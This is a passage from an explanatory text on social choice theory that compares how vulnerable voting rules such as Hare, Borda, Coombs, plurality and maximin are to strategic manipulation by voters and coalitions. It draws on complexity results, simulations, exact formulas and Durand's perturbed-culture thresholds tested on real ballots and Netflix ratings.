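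Elkind and Erdélyi prove, however, that the problem is NP-complete for Borda and Hare together, meaning that no known method is fast on every large instance. They start from an election that is hard to manipulate under Hare and insert many minor candidates directly below Q on every ballot. This gives Q such a large Borda lead that the manipulator can easily secure a Borda win, while Hare soon eliminates the added candidates and leaves the original problem. The difficulty comes from Hare, which is already hard to manipulate on its own.

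For coalitions, adding rules can make the problem easier. Planning a coalition's ballots is NP-hard for Borda alone, but Elkind and Erdélyi give a fast method for a coalition that must succeed under every positional rule at once. A candidate's score under any positional rule is a weighted sum of the number of ballots that rank the candidate in the top one, the top two and so on, so a candidate who leads on all of those counts leads under every positional rule. More generally, the difficulty of manipulating two rules at once can't be inferred from the difficulty of manipulating each separately. For example, Hare is hard to manipulate, and so is an artificial rule that elects whoever follows the Hare winner on a fixed list, but the problem for the pair is trivial because no candidate can win under both.

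Later work also considers attackers who bribe voters or change who takes part. Erdélyi, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra study both in *Bribery and Voter Control under Voting-Rule Uncertainty*. A thesis from the University of Rochester, *Hardness of Bribery and Control under Voting-Rule Uncertainty*, shows that how hard bribery is under each of two rules doesn't determine how hard it is when either might apply.

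This hardness does little to protect a small committee from manipulation, because with five candidates there are only 120 possible ballots, and a computer can try them all under every rule on the list.

### Is it worth hiding the rule?

Holliday and Pacuit concede that the idea is perhaps implausible for a democratic political election, and Elkind and Erdélyi also note that voters in political elections typically know the rule in advance. The idea is more realistic for a hiring committee, whose members might well agree to it if they consider all the rules on the list reasonable and want to discourage strategic voting. The strongest results also fit a committee better, because they concern voters who lie only when they are sure to gain. A member whose colleagues know her real views loses standing with them if she submits an insincere ranking, and she may not accept that for a mere chance of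 a better outcome.

These results all assume that the manipulator knows every other ballot. When members report in turn, only the last has this knowledge, and the chair could more simply keep it from her by collecting all the ballots at once. Hiding the rule adds protection when members already know each other's preferences from their discussions. Holliday and Pacuit leave open what happens when voters are unsure of both the rule and the other ballots.

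A shrewd voter may also guess the rule from the chair's announcement. With six voters, announcing "Borda or Hare" gives more opportunities for safe manipulation than announcing Hare alone, so only a chair who intends to use Borda has a reason to announce the pair. Holliday and Pacuit acknowledge this and conclude that a chair facing such voters should use only pairs that give fewer opportunities than either rule alone. They found such pairs for six voters but none for seven.

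The chair also gains power. Holliday and Pacuit insist that the chair choose the rule before seeing the votes. The chair can later explain the result by naming the rule and showing the count, which they consider an advantage over a lottery. But a chair who has sat through the discussion may be able to predict the ballots. In the five-voter election above, Hare elects A and Borda elects C, so the chair's private choice of rule decides who gets the job. Drawing the rule by lot would remove that power, but the explanation of the result would then depend on a lottery.

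## How often coalitions succeed in simulated electorates

In a public election, the voters know the rule, but one vote almost never changes the result. Slinko's *How the Size of a Coalition Affects Its Chances* cites calculations for Borda with three candidates and a large number of voters, n. They assume that every division of the voters among the six possible rankings is equally likely. A single voter can manipulate about 25/(12n) of these elections, or 0.2 percent with 1,000 voters. If coalitions of any size can form, they can manipulate about half of the elections, however large the electorate.

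Studies of large elections therefore usually look at coalitions.

### Testing for a coalition

A computer can't determine how often coalitions succeed by trying every combination of ballots. With m candidates and n voters, there are (m!)ⁿ combinations, or about 10⁷⁷ for three candidates and 99 voters. Ignoring who casts which ballot helps with three candidates but not with many more. With five candidates, a coalition of 49 voters can still submit more than 10⁴² different collections of ballots.

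To find out whether a coalition can replace the sincere winner W with Q, researchers need to test only the group of all voters who prefer Q to W. Reyhani and colleagues point out that members of this group may keep their sincere ballots, so if any part of the group can elect Q, the whole group can too. With m candidates, that leaves m − 1 coalitions to test, one for each losing candidate.

Green-Armytage wrote a separate test for each rule. The plurality test, as explained earlier, only checks whether Q wins when the whole coalition votes for Q, and the Hare and Coombs tests go through every order of elimination that ends with Q. The Borda and maximin tests work as follows when A's 49 supporters want to elect A in the 100-voter election:

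- **Borda:** The coalition puts A first, which gives A 122 points, and has 49 second places to share out. The other voters give B 99 points and C 30, so B can take up to 22 more and C the rest without catching A.
- **Maximin:** The coalition puts A first, which leaves A with 51 opponents in its worst contest. The program then checks whether the coalition can give B and C at least 52 opponents each in some contest. C already faces 73 against A, and B faces 52 against C if all 49 members bury B.

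Maximin gets harder to manipulate with more candidates, because the defeats that a coalition needs may form a cycle. In a cycle of three candidates, a ballot can support at most two of the three defeats. If each defeat needs ten extra votes, the coalition needs 15 members rather than ten to supply all 30.

### Where the preferences come from

The share of elections that pass such a test depends on how the researcher generates the electorate. Green-Armytage used three sources.

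The first is a spatial model like the one he used to test the Condorcet-Hare hybrids, which draws the positions of voters and candidates from a bell-shaped distribution. The second is impartial culture.

The third is the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey that asks people to rate politicians from 0 to 100. Green-Armytage used 21,474 responses from presidential election years between 1968 and 2008. In each of those years, people rated seven to 12 politicians. He treated every set of three, four, five or six of them as the candidates in an imaginary election, and everyone who ranked them without ties as the voters. This gave 931 elections with three candidates and 1,898 with five.

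The respondents had no obvious reason to lie, since their answers did not decide an election. But many of the contests are artificial. They can include, for example, a president and vice-president from the same party, who would be unlikely to stand against each other.

### The main results

The table gives the percentage of elections that a coalition can manipulate. The spatial figures are for four issues. Each spatial and impartial culture figure is based on 10,000 elections with 99 voters, so it is accurate to within about one percentage point.

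| Rule | Spatial, 3 candidates | Spatial, 5 | Survey, 3 | Survey, 5 | Impartial culture, 3 | Impartial culture, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hare | 3.1 | 11.8 | 3.1 | 13.2 | 16.0 | 47.0 |
| Runoff | 3.2 | 21.9 | 3.0 | 18.2 | 16.0 | 92.4 |
| Maximin | 19.8 | 40.9 | 28.0 | 50.6 | 95.1 | 99.5 |
| Plurality | 21.2 | 59.5 | 28.9 | 62.3 | 95.1 | 100.0 |
| Coombs | 39.7 | 80.7 | 65.7 | 98.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
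| Borda | 44.9 | 83.4 | 55.3 | 88.5 | 99.0 | 100.0 |

Hare and runoff are the least vulnerable, maximin and plurality are in the middle, and Coombs and Borda are the most vulnerable. Coombs is slightly less vulnerable than Borda in the spatial model but more vulnerable in the survey. Approval and range voting, in which voters rate the candidates instead of ranking them, are about as vulnerable as Borda and Coombs.

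Hare's advantage depends on having more than one issue. With one issue and five candidates, a coalition can manipulate Hare in 58.5 percent of elections, maximin in 58.4 percent and Coombs in 63.5 percent. With 16 issues, the figures are 4.5 percent for Hare, 35.6 percent for maximin and 80.6 percent for Coombs. With one issue, centre squeezes often make Hare vulnerable to compromising, while Coombs benefits because few voters rank a centrist last.

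Extra candidates make every rule more vulnerable. For very large fields, Green-Armytage tested only the simple plan mentioned earlier, in which the whole coalition puts Q first and the winner last. With four issues, the plan succeeds under Hare in 21.0 percent of elections with ten candidates, 50.4 percent with 20 and 71.5 percent with 30. Under maximin, the figures are 58.8, 71.2 and 75.9 percent. With 30 candidates, Hare appears only slightly more resistant than maximin, and it may not be more resistant at all, because this plan fails in many elections that a coalition could manipulate under Hare in other ways.

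These percentages measure how often some coalition can succeed, regardless of how large it must be. In the 100-voter election, the smallest successful coalition has two voters under plurality, 27 under Borda, 37 under Coombs and 49 under maximin, but the election counts as manipulable under all four rules. The tests also assume that everyone outside the coalition votes sincerely, so they don't account for retaliation by the winner's supporters.

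### Which strategies the coalitions use

Green-Armytage also tested the two parts of the simple plan separately. The next table gives the percentages for five candidates, four issues and 99 voters.

| Rule | Any strategy | Simple plan | Compromising only | Burying only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hare | 11.8 | 6.8 | 6.6 | 0 |
| Runoff | 21.9 | 9.3 | 9.3 | 0 |
| Maximin | 40.9 | 38.8 | 0.8 | 28.8 |
| Plurality | 59.5 | 59.5 | 59.4 | 0 |
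| Coombs | 80.7 | 79.0 | 0 | 78.4 |
| Borda | 83.4 | 79.9 | 30.8 | 54.9 |

Differences of a few tenths of a point between columns, such as plurality's, are sampling noise.

The zeros follow from the immunities proved earlier. Hare and Coombs are vulnerable to opposite kinds of lie, but burying succeeds under Coombs about 12 times as often as compromising does under Hare. In the survey elections with five candidates, the rates are 93.2 percent for Coombs and 7.3 percent for Hare.

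Maximin is vulnerable almost only to burying, but letting coalitions use compromising as well raises their success rate by ten percentage points. Some coalition members rank a third candidate above Q, the candidate the coalition is trying to elect. When they move Q to the top, fewer voters oppose Q in the pairwise contest with that third candidate.

Across all the rules and sources of preferences, the simple plan works in about 95 percent of manipulable elections. The share is 98 percent for Coombs, 97 for Borda and 96 for maximin, but only 67 for Hare and 55 for runoff. To exploit Coombs or Borda, coalition members therefore usually need to know only which candidate to put first and which to put last. The other manipulable elections under Hare often seem to need a push-over, which is much harder to organise, so the overall percentages probably understate Hare's practical advantage.

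### Why impartial culture makes most rules look hopeless

Under impartial culture with three candidates, the coalition success rate for Coombs rises from 62.3 percent with nine voters to almost 100 percent with 99. The rates for plurality, maximin and Borda also reach 100 percent by 999 voters. Hare's rate rises only slightly, from 13.6 percent with nine voters to 16.0 percent with 99 and 16.6 percent with 999.

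To see why, suppose 16 voters hold each of the six rankings of A, B and C, and one more voter ranks A>B>C. A wins narrowly under all these rules. But 48 of the 97 voters prefer B to A, so B's potential coalition is much larger than A's lead. Suppose all 48 submit B>C>A.

| Rule and count | Sincere A, B, C | After the lie A, B, C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality: first places | 33, 32, 32 | 33, 48, 16 | B wins |
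| Borda: points | 98, 97, 96 | 82, 113, 96 | B wins |
| Maximin: most voters against | 48, 49, 49 | 64, 49, 65 | B wins |
| Coombs: last places | 32, 32, 33 | 48, 32, 17 | A goes out, and B beats C by 65 to 32 |

A is safe from manipulation under Hare because A is the Condorcet winner and has 33 of the 97 first places, just over a third. Green-Armytage proves that a Condorcet winner with more than a third of first places is always safe under Hare, however many candidates run, but not under the other four rules once the electorate is large enough.

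In large electorates under impartial culture, the six possible rankings of three candidates are almost equally common, so the winner's lead is tiny compared with the number of voters who would prefer somebody else. Under most rules, a coalition of that size can easily overturn the result. Under Hare, a coalition's success depends on whether the winner's share of first places is slightly above or slightly below a threshold such as one third. Adding voters brings that share closer to the threshold but doesn't make either side much more likely, so the proportion of elections that coalitions can manipulate under Hare levels off.

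Runoff gives the same protection with three candidates but not with four, because a coalition can then push A into third place, as in the 241-voter election used earlier for Hare. With four candidates and 999 voters drawn under impartial culture, a coalition can manipulate runoff in 99.9 percent of elections and Hare in 34.1 percent.

A figure of 100 percent for Borda or plurality mostly reflects the assumption that nearly every election is close, whereas real plurality elections don't usually end with all the candidates almost level. Hare can resist manipulation even in such electorates, which shows that it can protect a winner with a very small lead. Durand departs from impartial culture by giving one ranking extra weight, and finds that this single change predicts the rules' relative vulnerability well.

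### Exact results and other studies

For three candidates, researchers can replace simulation with exact formulas if they assume that every division of the voters among the six rankings is equally likely. *The vulnerability of four social choice functions to coalitional manipulation of preferences* (Lepelley and Mbih, 1994) derives such formulas for plurality, runoff and anti-plurality, which elects the candidate with the fewest last places. It gives only numerical results for Coombs, but *Analytical representation of probabilities under the IAC condition* (Huang and Chua, 2000) provides the exact formula.

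The method starts from the number of voters who hold each of the six rankings, n₁ to n₆. A coalition can succeed when these numbers satisfy certain inequalities, such as one candidate having more first places than another. Counting the whole-number solutions gives a polynomial in n, the total number of voters, with coefficients that repeat in a fixed pattern as n increases. Dividing this count by the number of ways to distribute n voters among the rankings gives the share of distributions in which a coalition can succeed. With 99 voters, Huang and Chua's formulas give 11.0 percent for runoff and 28.1 percent for plurality, close to the limits for very large electorates.

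Favardin and colleagues added Borda and Copeland, breaking ties in favor of the alphabetically first candidate. The table combines the limits from these studies. Those for Borda and Copeland come from Slinko.

| Rule | Limit for large electorates | Percent |
|---|---|---|
| Hare and runoff | 1/9 | 11.1 |
| Copeland | 3/16 | 18.8 |
| Plurality | 7/24 | 29.2 |
| Coombs | 31/72 | 43.1 |
| Borda | about 1/2 | about 50 |
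| Anti-plurality | 14/27 | 51.9 |

Copeland's figure falls between those of Hare and plurality, but it depends on the alphabetical tie-break. Majority cycles make up one sixteenth of large elections under this assumption, and a coalition can manipulate all of them by compromising. In another two sixteenths of elections, a coalition must bury the Condorcet winner to create a cycle that the tie-break resolves in its favour. If cycles were left as three-way ties, neither manipulation would count as a gain by weak dominance.

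Although Copeland's figure is lower than Borda's, Favardin and colleagues give an election in which a manipulation works under Copeland but not under Borda.

The results for Hare also hold under other assumptions about voters' preferences. Lepelley and Valognes (2003), in *Voting Rules, Manipulability and Social Homogeneity*, compared eight rules in three-candidate elections while varying how similar the voters' preferences were. Imagine an urn with one ball for each ranking. Drawing a ball for each voter and putting it back gives impartial culture. Adding a copy of the ball after each draw makes rankings that have already been drawn more likely to come up again, and makes every division of the voters among the rankings equally likely. Lepelley and Valognes found that the order of the rules can depend heavily on how similar preferences are, but Hare was always the least manipulable.

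Green-Armytage summarises three other studies whose results agree. In 1985, Chamberlin simulated four-candidate elections under plurality, Borda, Hare and Coombs. Hare was the least manipulable and Borda the most, both under impartial culture and in a spatial model. In 2006, Favardin and Lepelley assumed that all divisions of the votes were equally likely and ranked Hare and runoff as least manipulable, followed by maximin, plurality, Coombs and Borda. Tideman, also in 2006, used data from 87 elections and ranked the methods from least to most manipulable as Hare, maximin, runoff, plurality and Borda.

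*Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules* (Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman, 2015) is the widest comparison, testing 54 rules on three-candidate elections from six sources. The largest source was the Politbarometer, a German survey in which people rate politicians. 610 surveys from 1977 to 2008 yielded 126,637 simulated elections. A coalition could manipulate Hare in 2.0 percent of these elections, maximin and Nanson in 15.4 percent, Baldwin in 15.6, plurality in 22.5, Coombs in 34.3 and Borda in 37.7. Copeland was not tested.

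Hare, Baldwin and Coombs each eliminate the candidate with the fewest points, and they differ only in how many points a second place earns. It earns nothing under Hare, half as much as a first place under Baldwin, and as much as a first place under Coombs. The share of simulated elections that a coalition can manipulate rises with every increase in that value. It is 2.6 percent when a second place is worth one tenth of a first place, and 6.1 percent when it is worth three tenths.

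Green-Armytage and colleagues also tried electing any Condorcet winner before applying the original rule. This reduced the manipulable share of elections from 34.3 to 23.7 percent for Coombs and from 22.5 to 20.0 percent for plurality. It made no difference for Hare, and they prove that it never does with three candidates. Woodall's hybrid had a small lead over Hare in three-candidate simulations where all coalition members cast the same ballot, so that lead must come from the same-ballot restriction.

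Green-Armytage and colleagues compared the six sources by how closely the rules' scores agreed. The German and American surveys had a correlation of 0.99, where 1 would mean perfect agreement, but the German survey and impartial culture had a correlation of only 0.57. The one-issue spatial model was also unusual, and Hare was not the most resistant rule in it. They consider that model unrealistic for elections to office because it implies that every voter ranks one of the two candidates at the ends of the line last, whereas real voters rank all sorts of candidates last.

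### Why small groups can give the opposite order

Borda is last or nearly last in most of these comparisons, but Saari's study of small groups, described earlier, found it the least vulnerable positional rule with three candidates. Saari himself noticed the conflict with Chamberlin's simulations. Rules that resist small groups seemed open to large ones, and vice versa.

His geometric explanation treats every possible electorate as a point in a space, with borders wherever two candidates tie. A small group can move the point only a short distance, so it can change the order of two candidates only near a border. The total area of the borders therefore strongly affects how often such a group can succeed. Borda's evenly spaced points give its regions a symmetrical shape with relatively little border, just as a square has the shortest perimeter of all rectangles with the same area.

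A large coalition doesn't need to start near a border, so this protection helps Borda much less. The coalition's success depends on how far it can move the result, which gives plurality an advantage because many potential members have nothing to add. In the 100-voter election, only three of the 51 voters who prefer B to A can add a vote for B under plurality, while all 49 of A's supporters can take a point from B under Borda.

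Saari's order also changes with the number of candidates. With four, the least vulnerable positional rule gives one point to each of a voter's top two candidates. With five, it gives two points to each of the top two and one to the third. In both cases, Borda is nearly as resistant as the best rule, while plurality is much more vulnerable.

The coalition size needed to change a result depends on how voters' preferences are distributed. For positional and elimination rules, Slinko proves that when all divisions of voters among the possible rankings are equally likely, the chance that k of n voters can change the result is at most a constant times k/n. A coalition must then include a substantial fraction of the electorate to keep its chance of success from shrinking toward zero as n grows. Under impartial culture, a coalition whose size grows only with √n is enough. In an electorate of a million,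 that could mean thousands of voters instead of hundreds of thousands.

The two kinds of study therefore suit different elections. Saari was thinking of bodies such as professional societies, where few members are likely to vote strategically or to know enough to succeed. The coalition studies are a better guide where a party or interest group can tell a large share of the voters how to fill in their ballots. Saari's ranking covers only positional rules, so it isn't evidence against Hare, which also had one of the lowest single-voter indices in most of the exhaustive searches.

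## A one-parameter model and its test on real ballots

Under impartial culture no candidate has a real lead, so coalitions can overturn nearly every large election under most rules. Durand asks how strong the winner has to be before coalitions stop succeeding. This threshold depends on the rule and predicts fairly well which rules coalitions can manipulate most often in real data.

### The perturbed culture

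The model slightly modifies impartial culture. Each voter independently holds a fixed reference ranking, A>B>…>Z, with probability θ, and otherwise draws one of the m! possible rankings at random. The model is the same as impartial culture when θ is 0, and all voters agree when θ is 1.

With three candidates, 1,000 voters and θ = 0.1, about 100 voters hold the reference ranking, A>B>C. The other 900 spread evenly over all six rankings, 150 to each. The expected result is 250 voters for A>B>C and 150 for each of the other five rankings.

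Williamson and Sargent introduced this model in 1967, and it later became known as the perturbed culture. Durand proved that plurality, runoff and Hare each have a threshold value of θ. As the electorate grows, the probability that some coalition can manipulate the election tends to 1 if θ is below the threshold and to 0 if θ is above it. In 2026 Durand extended the result to the other standard ranked rules.

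### Deriving the thresholds for plurality and Coombs

For large electorates, it is enough to compare expected vote shares, because random deviations become negligible relative to the number of voters.

Under plurality, A gets first places from all the reference voters and from one in m of the random voters, a share of θ + (1 − θ)/m. Suppose a coalition wants to elect B. Its potential members are the voters who prefer B to A, which is half of the random voters, or (1 − θ)/2. If they all vote for B, they succeed when

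(1 − θ)/2 > θ + (1 − θ)/m.

Multiplying by 2m and collecting terms gives θ < (m − 2)/(3m − 2). With three candidates, the threshold is 1/7, or about 0.14. In the example with θ = 0.1, A has 400 first places and 450 voters prefer B to A, so the coalition wins. If θ is 0.25, A has 500 first places and 375 voters prefer B to A, so the coalition fails.

Chance still matters in small electorates. With three candidates and θ = 0.25, random variation makes B's coalition large enough in roughly 9 percent of elections with 100 voters, but in only about one in 100,000 elections with 1,000 voters. Durand proved that convergence is exponentially fast for any θ other than the threshold, though it is slower close to the threshold.

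Under Coombs, the coalition has to give A more last places than anyone else. Its (1 − θ)/2 members all submit B>C>…>Z>A. Nobody outside the coalition puts A last, since they all prefer A to B. The main obstacle is Z, whom all the reference voters put last. Z also gets last places from the random voters who put Z last and prefer A to B, a share of (1 − θ)/(2m). The coalition therefore eliminates A in the first round when

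(1 − θ)/2 > θ + (1 − θ)/(2m),

which simplifies to θ < (m − 1)/(3m − 1). After that, Z and the other candidates go out from the bottom of the reference ranking upward, and B wins. Waiting for a later round wouldn't help the coalition, because with fewer candidates left, each gets a larger share of the random last places.

This calculation is for Coombs without the early stop, but the stop wouldn't change the threshold. Below the threshold, A has less than half of the first places, so the count continues and A is eliminated. B then has a majority and wins at once.

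With five candidates and θ = 0.25, a coalition of 37.5 percent of the voters can manipulate Coombs but not plurality. Under plurality it would have to exceed A's 40 percent of first places, while under Coombs it only has to exceed the 32.5 percent of last places that Z gets from other voters.

### Thresholds for the other rules

The table gives the threshold for each rule. In the model, A's expected share against each rival is (1 + θ)/2, so each threshold corresponds to the head-to-head share A needs to be safe. The last column gives this share for five candidates.

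| Rule | Threshold | 3 candidates | 5 candidates | 11 candidates | Share A needs with 5, percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hare | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50.0 |
| Runoff | (m − 3)/(5m − 3) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 54.5 |
| Maximin, Ranked Pairs, Schulze | 1/7 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 57.1 |
| Baldwin, Nanson, Kemeny | (m − 2)/(4m − 5) | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 60.0 |
| Plurality | (m − 2)/(3m − 2) | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 61.5 |
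| Black | 1/4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 62.5 |
| Copeland | 1/4 from five candidates up | Depends on tie-break | 0.25 | 0.25 | 62.5 |
| Coombs | (m − 1)/(3m − 1) | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 64.3 |
| Bucklin | (m − 2)/(2m − 2) | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 68.8 |
| Borda | (m − 2)/(m + 1) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 75.0 |
| Veto | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 |

Bucklin counts first places, then first and second places together, and so on until some candidate has been counted on more than half the ballots. If several have, the one counted on the most ballots wins. Veto is another name for anti-plurality.

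Hare's threshold is zero because A is a super Condorcet winner in the expected profile. When k candidates remain, A's share is θ + (1 − θ)/k, which exceeds 1/k for any positive θ. Impartial culture is therefore the only case in this model where coalitions keep succeeding against Hare as the electorate grows.

Runoff is harder for the coalition to manipulate than plurality. A would beat B in the final, so the coalition has to lift both B and another candidate above A in the first round. With three candidates, it never has enough votes to do this if θ is positive. Adding more candidates makes this easier because it shrinks A's share of the random first places.

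For the rules based on pairwise contests, manipulability depends on the share of voters who rank A above both B and some third candidate C, because these voters keep supporting A against C whatever the coalition does. This share is θ + (1 − θ)/3, which counts all the reference voters and a third of the random ones.

- **Copeland and Black:** The coalition can make A lose to C if this share is below one half, which means θ < 1/4. This is the point at which A stops being a resistant Condorcet winner.
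- **Maximin:** A must lose to C by more than B loses to A, so the share must be below (1 − θ)/2. This gives θ < 1/7, the limit of the pair-safe condition.
- **Baldwin and Nanson:** A's defeats by all the other candidates together must outweigh A's win over B, as in the set-safe condition. More candidates make more defeats possible, so the threshold rises with m.

Borda's resistance to manipulation falls fastest as candidates are added. On each reference ballot, B is only one point behind A, while each additional candidate lets coalition members rank B one place further above A. After the manipulation, B leads A by (m − 2)(1 − θ)/3 − θ points per voter, which is positive for any θ below 1 if there are enough candidates.

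Durand found that Young's rule, which elects the candidate who needs the fewest voters removed to become the Condorcet winner, has the same threshold as maximin. Dodgson's rule elects the candidate who needs the fewest swaps of neighbouring candidates on the ballots to become the Condorcet winner, and it has the same threshold as Baldwin's rule.

### Copeland with three or four candidates

When there are few candidates, Copeland has no single threshold because the coalition may need a favourable tie-break to win. With three candidates, the coalition can at best force a three-way tie. If the tie-break favours the coalition's candidate, Copeland's threshold is 1/4, the same as Black's. If a Hare count breaks the tie, the threshold is 0.

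With four candidates, the result also depends on whether the number of voters is odd or even. With an even number, as shown earlier, the coalition can elect B outright if a pairwise tie is worth less than a win, so the threshold is 1/4 whatever the tie-break. With an odd number, B can only tie for first place. If the tie-break goes against B and θ is between 0 and 1/4, coalitions almost always fail in large odd electorates but almost always succeed in large even ones.

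### Real ballots and film ratings

Durand compared the thresholds with two datasets. The first comes from ballots that FairVote had collected from 172 American elections under Hare, including races for mayor, sheriff, district attorney and school director. To limit computing time, Durand kept the 162 elections with at most 11 candidates, which had between 1,560 and 299,107 voters.

Voters could typically rank only three candidates. Durand put the unranked candidates in random order at the bottom of each ballot and did this 62 times for each election, which produced 10,044 profiles.

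The second dataset uses films as candidates. Netflix had released about 100 million ratings, from one to five stars, for a competition to predict users' tastes. To create an election with m candidates, Durand started with the film that the most users had rated, then repeatedly added the film that the largest number of users had rated along with all the films already chosen. The voters were the users who had rated all m films, except those who gave them all the same rating.

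Durand then removed those films and repeated the process until fewer than 1,000 voters were left. Doing this for 3 to 11 films gave 2,243 elections with up to 91,880 voters. For each election, Durand ordered equally rated films at random in five ways, which gave 11,215 profiles. Users had a reason to rate films honestly, since Netflix based its recommendations on their ratings.

More than 99 percent of the profiles in each dataset have a Condorcet winner. Some Condorcet winners are resistant, meaning that no coalition can stop them from winning under any rule that always elects Condorcet winners. There is a resistant winner in 41 percent of the FairVote profiles but only 7 percent of the Netflix profiles, so coalitions succeed much more often in the Netflix data.

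### SVVAMP and its undecided cases

To test whether a coalition could succeed, Durand used SVVAMP (Simulator of Various Voting Algorithms in Manipulating Populations), a free Python package. An early version, called SWAMP, appeared in *Towards less manipulable voting systems*. Durand, Mathieu and Noirie (2016) presented it under its current name in *SVVAMP*. *svvamp 0.12.0* explains that users can import their own ballots or generate preferences from several probability models.

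For each losing candidate Q, the program estimates how many manipulators Q needs and compares this with the number of voters who prefer Q to the winner. An exact count can take too long, so for some rules the program finds only a lower and an upper bound. A coalition can succeed if the available voters reach the upper bound for some Q, and none can if they fall short of the lower bound for every Q. Otherwise the profile remains undecided.

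These undecided cases had made Baldwin and Copeland look better than they were in Durand's 2023 study of the same two datasets. SVVAMP had found fewer successful coalitions against them than against maximin, but it had also left many profiles undecided. With better algorithms, Baldwin later turned out to be no better than maximin with three candidates and worse with more, while Copeland did about as badly as Black with five or more.

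In the 2026 results, about 5 percent of profiles with at least five candidates are undecided for Dodgson in both datasets, and 4 percent are undecided for Copeland in the FairVote data. The share is very low for almost all the other rules.

### How well the thresholds predict the results

Coalitions can manipulate Hare in fewer than 12 percent of the Netflix profiles for every number of candidates from three to 11. The rules that share a threshold also have similar rates. With five or more candidates, the rates for maximin, Ranked Pairs and Schulze differ by less than half a percentage point in both datasets, and so do the rates for Baldwin, Nanson and Kemeny. Copeland's rate is within about one point of Black's in the Netflix data and within four in the FairVote data.

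The model also predicts how the order of the methods changes as candidates are added. Runoff is as resistant as Hare with three candidates, but its threshold rises with more candidates and reaches maximin's at nine. In the Netflix data, runoff becomes more vulnerable than maximin between seven and eight candidates. Maximin, Baldwin and plurality have the same threshold with three candidates, but their thresholds separate in that order as candidates are added. Their manipulation rates follow the same pattern.

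Durand did not use Green-Armytage's survey elections, so they are an independent check. In those elections, plurality and maximin were about equally vulnerable with three candidates, and plurality was clearly more vulnerable with five, as the thresholds predict.

Durand ranked the rules by their thresholds for five candidates and by their manipulation rates in each dataset. The rankings match closely, with Coombs and Bucklin as the main exceptions. Bucklin does worse than predicted with three candidates and better with more. Coombs is consistently more manipulable than predicted. It was also more vulnerable than Borda in Green-Armytage's survey elections with five candidates, although Borda's threshold is much higher.

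Durand attributes Coombs's poor fit to the bottom of the model's rankings. All the reference voters put the same candidate, Z, last, which protects A because the coalition has to give A more last places than Z has. Real voters disagree more about who is worst, so a smaller coalition may be enough. The model also gives A no advantage in last places over any candidate except Z, which is why veto has a threshold of 1. For Bucklin, the problem is that all the reference voters have the same second choice, third choice and so on.

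The success of the other predictions is impressive for a model whose only adjustable parameter is the number of candidates. Durand's explanation is that most elections have one candidate who is stronger than the rest, and the rules differ in how strong that candidate must be to be safe from manipulation. Leaders vary in strength within a dataset, but those in the FairVote elections are stronger than those in the Netflix ones, which lowers the manipulation rate for every rule and leaves the order of the rules much the same.

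Durand also counted how many losing films a coalition could elect. With 11 films, the average was about 0.3 under Hare, 5 under Schulze and 8 under both Borda and runoff. Under plurality and Coombs, a coalition could elect almost any film.

### Weaknesses of the model and the data

The perturbed culture leaves out the kind of election in which Hare does worst. In any group of candidates that includes A, A has more than an average share of first places, so a centre squeeze almost never occurs in a large electorate. In the centre-squeeze election used earlier, a coalition can manipulate Hare but not maximin or Coombs, and a model with a single reference ranking can't produce this reversal. Hare's threshold of zero therefore shows how well it resists manipulation when the leader has broad first-choice support, but not how well it does when the winner is a compromise candidate between two large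 camps.

Such elections were rare in the American data, so this weakness matters less there than it might in an electorate divided along a single issue. Durand reports preliminary signs that Hare's advantage also holds in the Mallows model, where a ranking becomes less likely the more it differs from the reference ranking. But this model, too, has only one reference ranking, so it doesn't test what happens with two opposing camps.

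The model also treats all of A's rivals as equally strong head to head. In the 100-voter election, B beats A by 51 to 49 (θ = 0.02) but beats C by 97 to 3 (θ = 0.94). The closer contest is the better guide in this election. At θ = 0.02 with three candidates, the model correctly predicts that Hare and runoff will resist coalitions and that maximin, Coombs and Borda will not.

The data have their own weaknesses. Films don't campaign or belong to parties, and users choose which ones to watch. Someone who rates 11 films from one to five stars must give several the same rating, so part of the ranking is random. If a voter ranked only three of 11 candidates in an election, the other eight places on the completed ballot are random. This randomness particularly affects Borda, Coombs and veto, which depend on the lower places. It also makes the data a little more like the model, which mixes real agreement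 with random rankings.

The profiles provide less independent evidence than their large number suggests. The 62 versions of each FairVote election differ only in how they fill in the missing ranks, so the FairVote sample is really 162 elections. With that many elections, a manipulation rate of 4 percent has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. The Netflix data contain only 72 separate elections with 11 candidates. Small differences between rules are therefore unreliable, but the gap between Hare and Borda is far too large to be due to sampling error.

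The thresholds cover only rules that use rankings. Approval and range voting need information about how strongly voters like each candidate, which the model doesn't provide. Durand's 2023 simulations included both methods, and in each dataset both were more vulnerable to manipulation than any rule that always elects Condorcet winners could be.

A threshold also doesn't measure how much influence one dishonest voter has. Oesterheld (2026), in *How Many Votes is a Lie Worth?*, measures this by how many extra copies of her honest ballot a voter would need to do at least as well as with her best lie. Under many rules, this number grows in proportion to the electorate. Under Borda with m candidates, it is m − 2. An honest Borda ballot and m − 2 copies put any candidate Q at least m − 1 points ahead of every candidate the voter ranks below Q, and m − 1 points is the largest lead a single false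 ballot can give.

Oesterheld proves that no rule can guarantee a lower number than Borda's for every size of electorate if it treats voters alike and allows every candidate to win. Borda is therefore the best such rule by this measure, although it is among the worst by Durand's. As with Saari's results for small groups, the difference comes from group size, since Durand's coalitions can include nearly half the electorate.

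Durand assumes that a coalition knows every other ballot and coordinates perfectly, while everyone else votes sincerely. *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules* (Yoshimura, 2026) examines how much of this information a single voter needs. She has seen some of the other ballots and will lie only if this might help her and can't hurt her, whatever the unseen ballots contain. For any rule that uses only first choices and meets three basic fairness and consistency conditions, there is some situation in which seeing half the electorate's ballots, rounded up, is enough to give her such an opportunity.

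## What a strategist must compute and know

A voter who has seen all the other ballots still has to find a false ballot that gets her a better result. With four candidates she can try all 24 rankings, but with 20 there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. Under some rules she can avoid this search by building the ballot one place at a time.

### Building a false ballot from the top down

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, gave a method for building a strategic ballot. The strategist ranks the chosen candidate first, then fills each lower place with someone who can be ranked there without preventing the chosen candidate from winning. Elkind and Erdélyi later applied this method to several rules at once.

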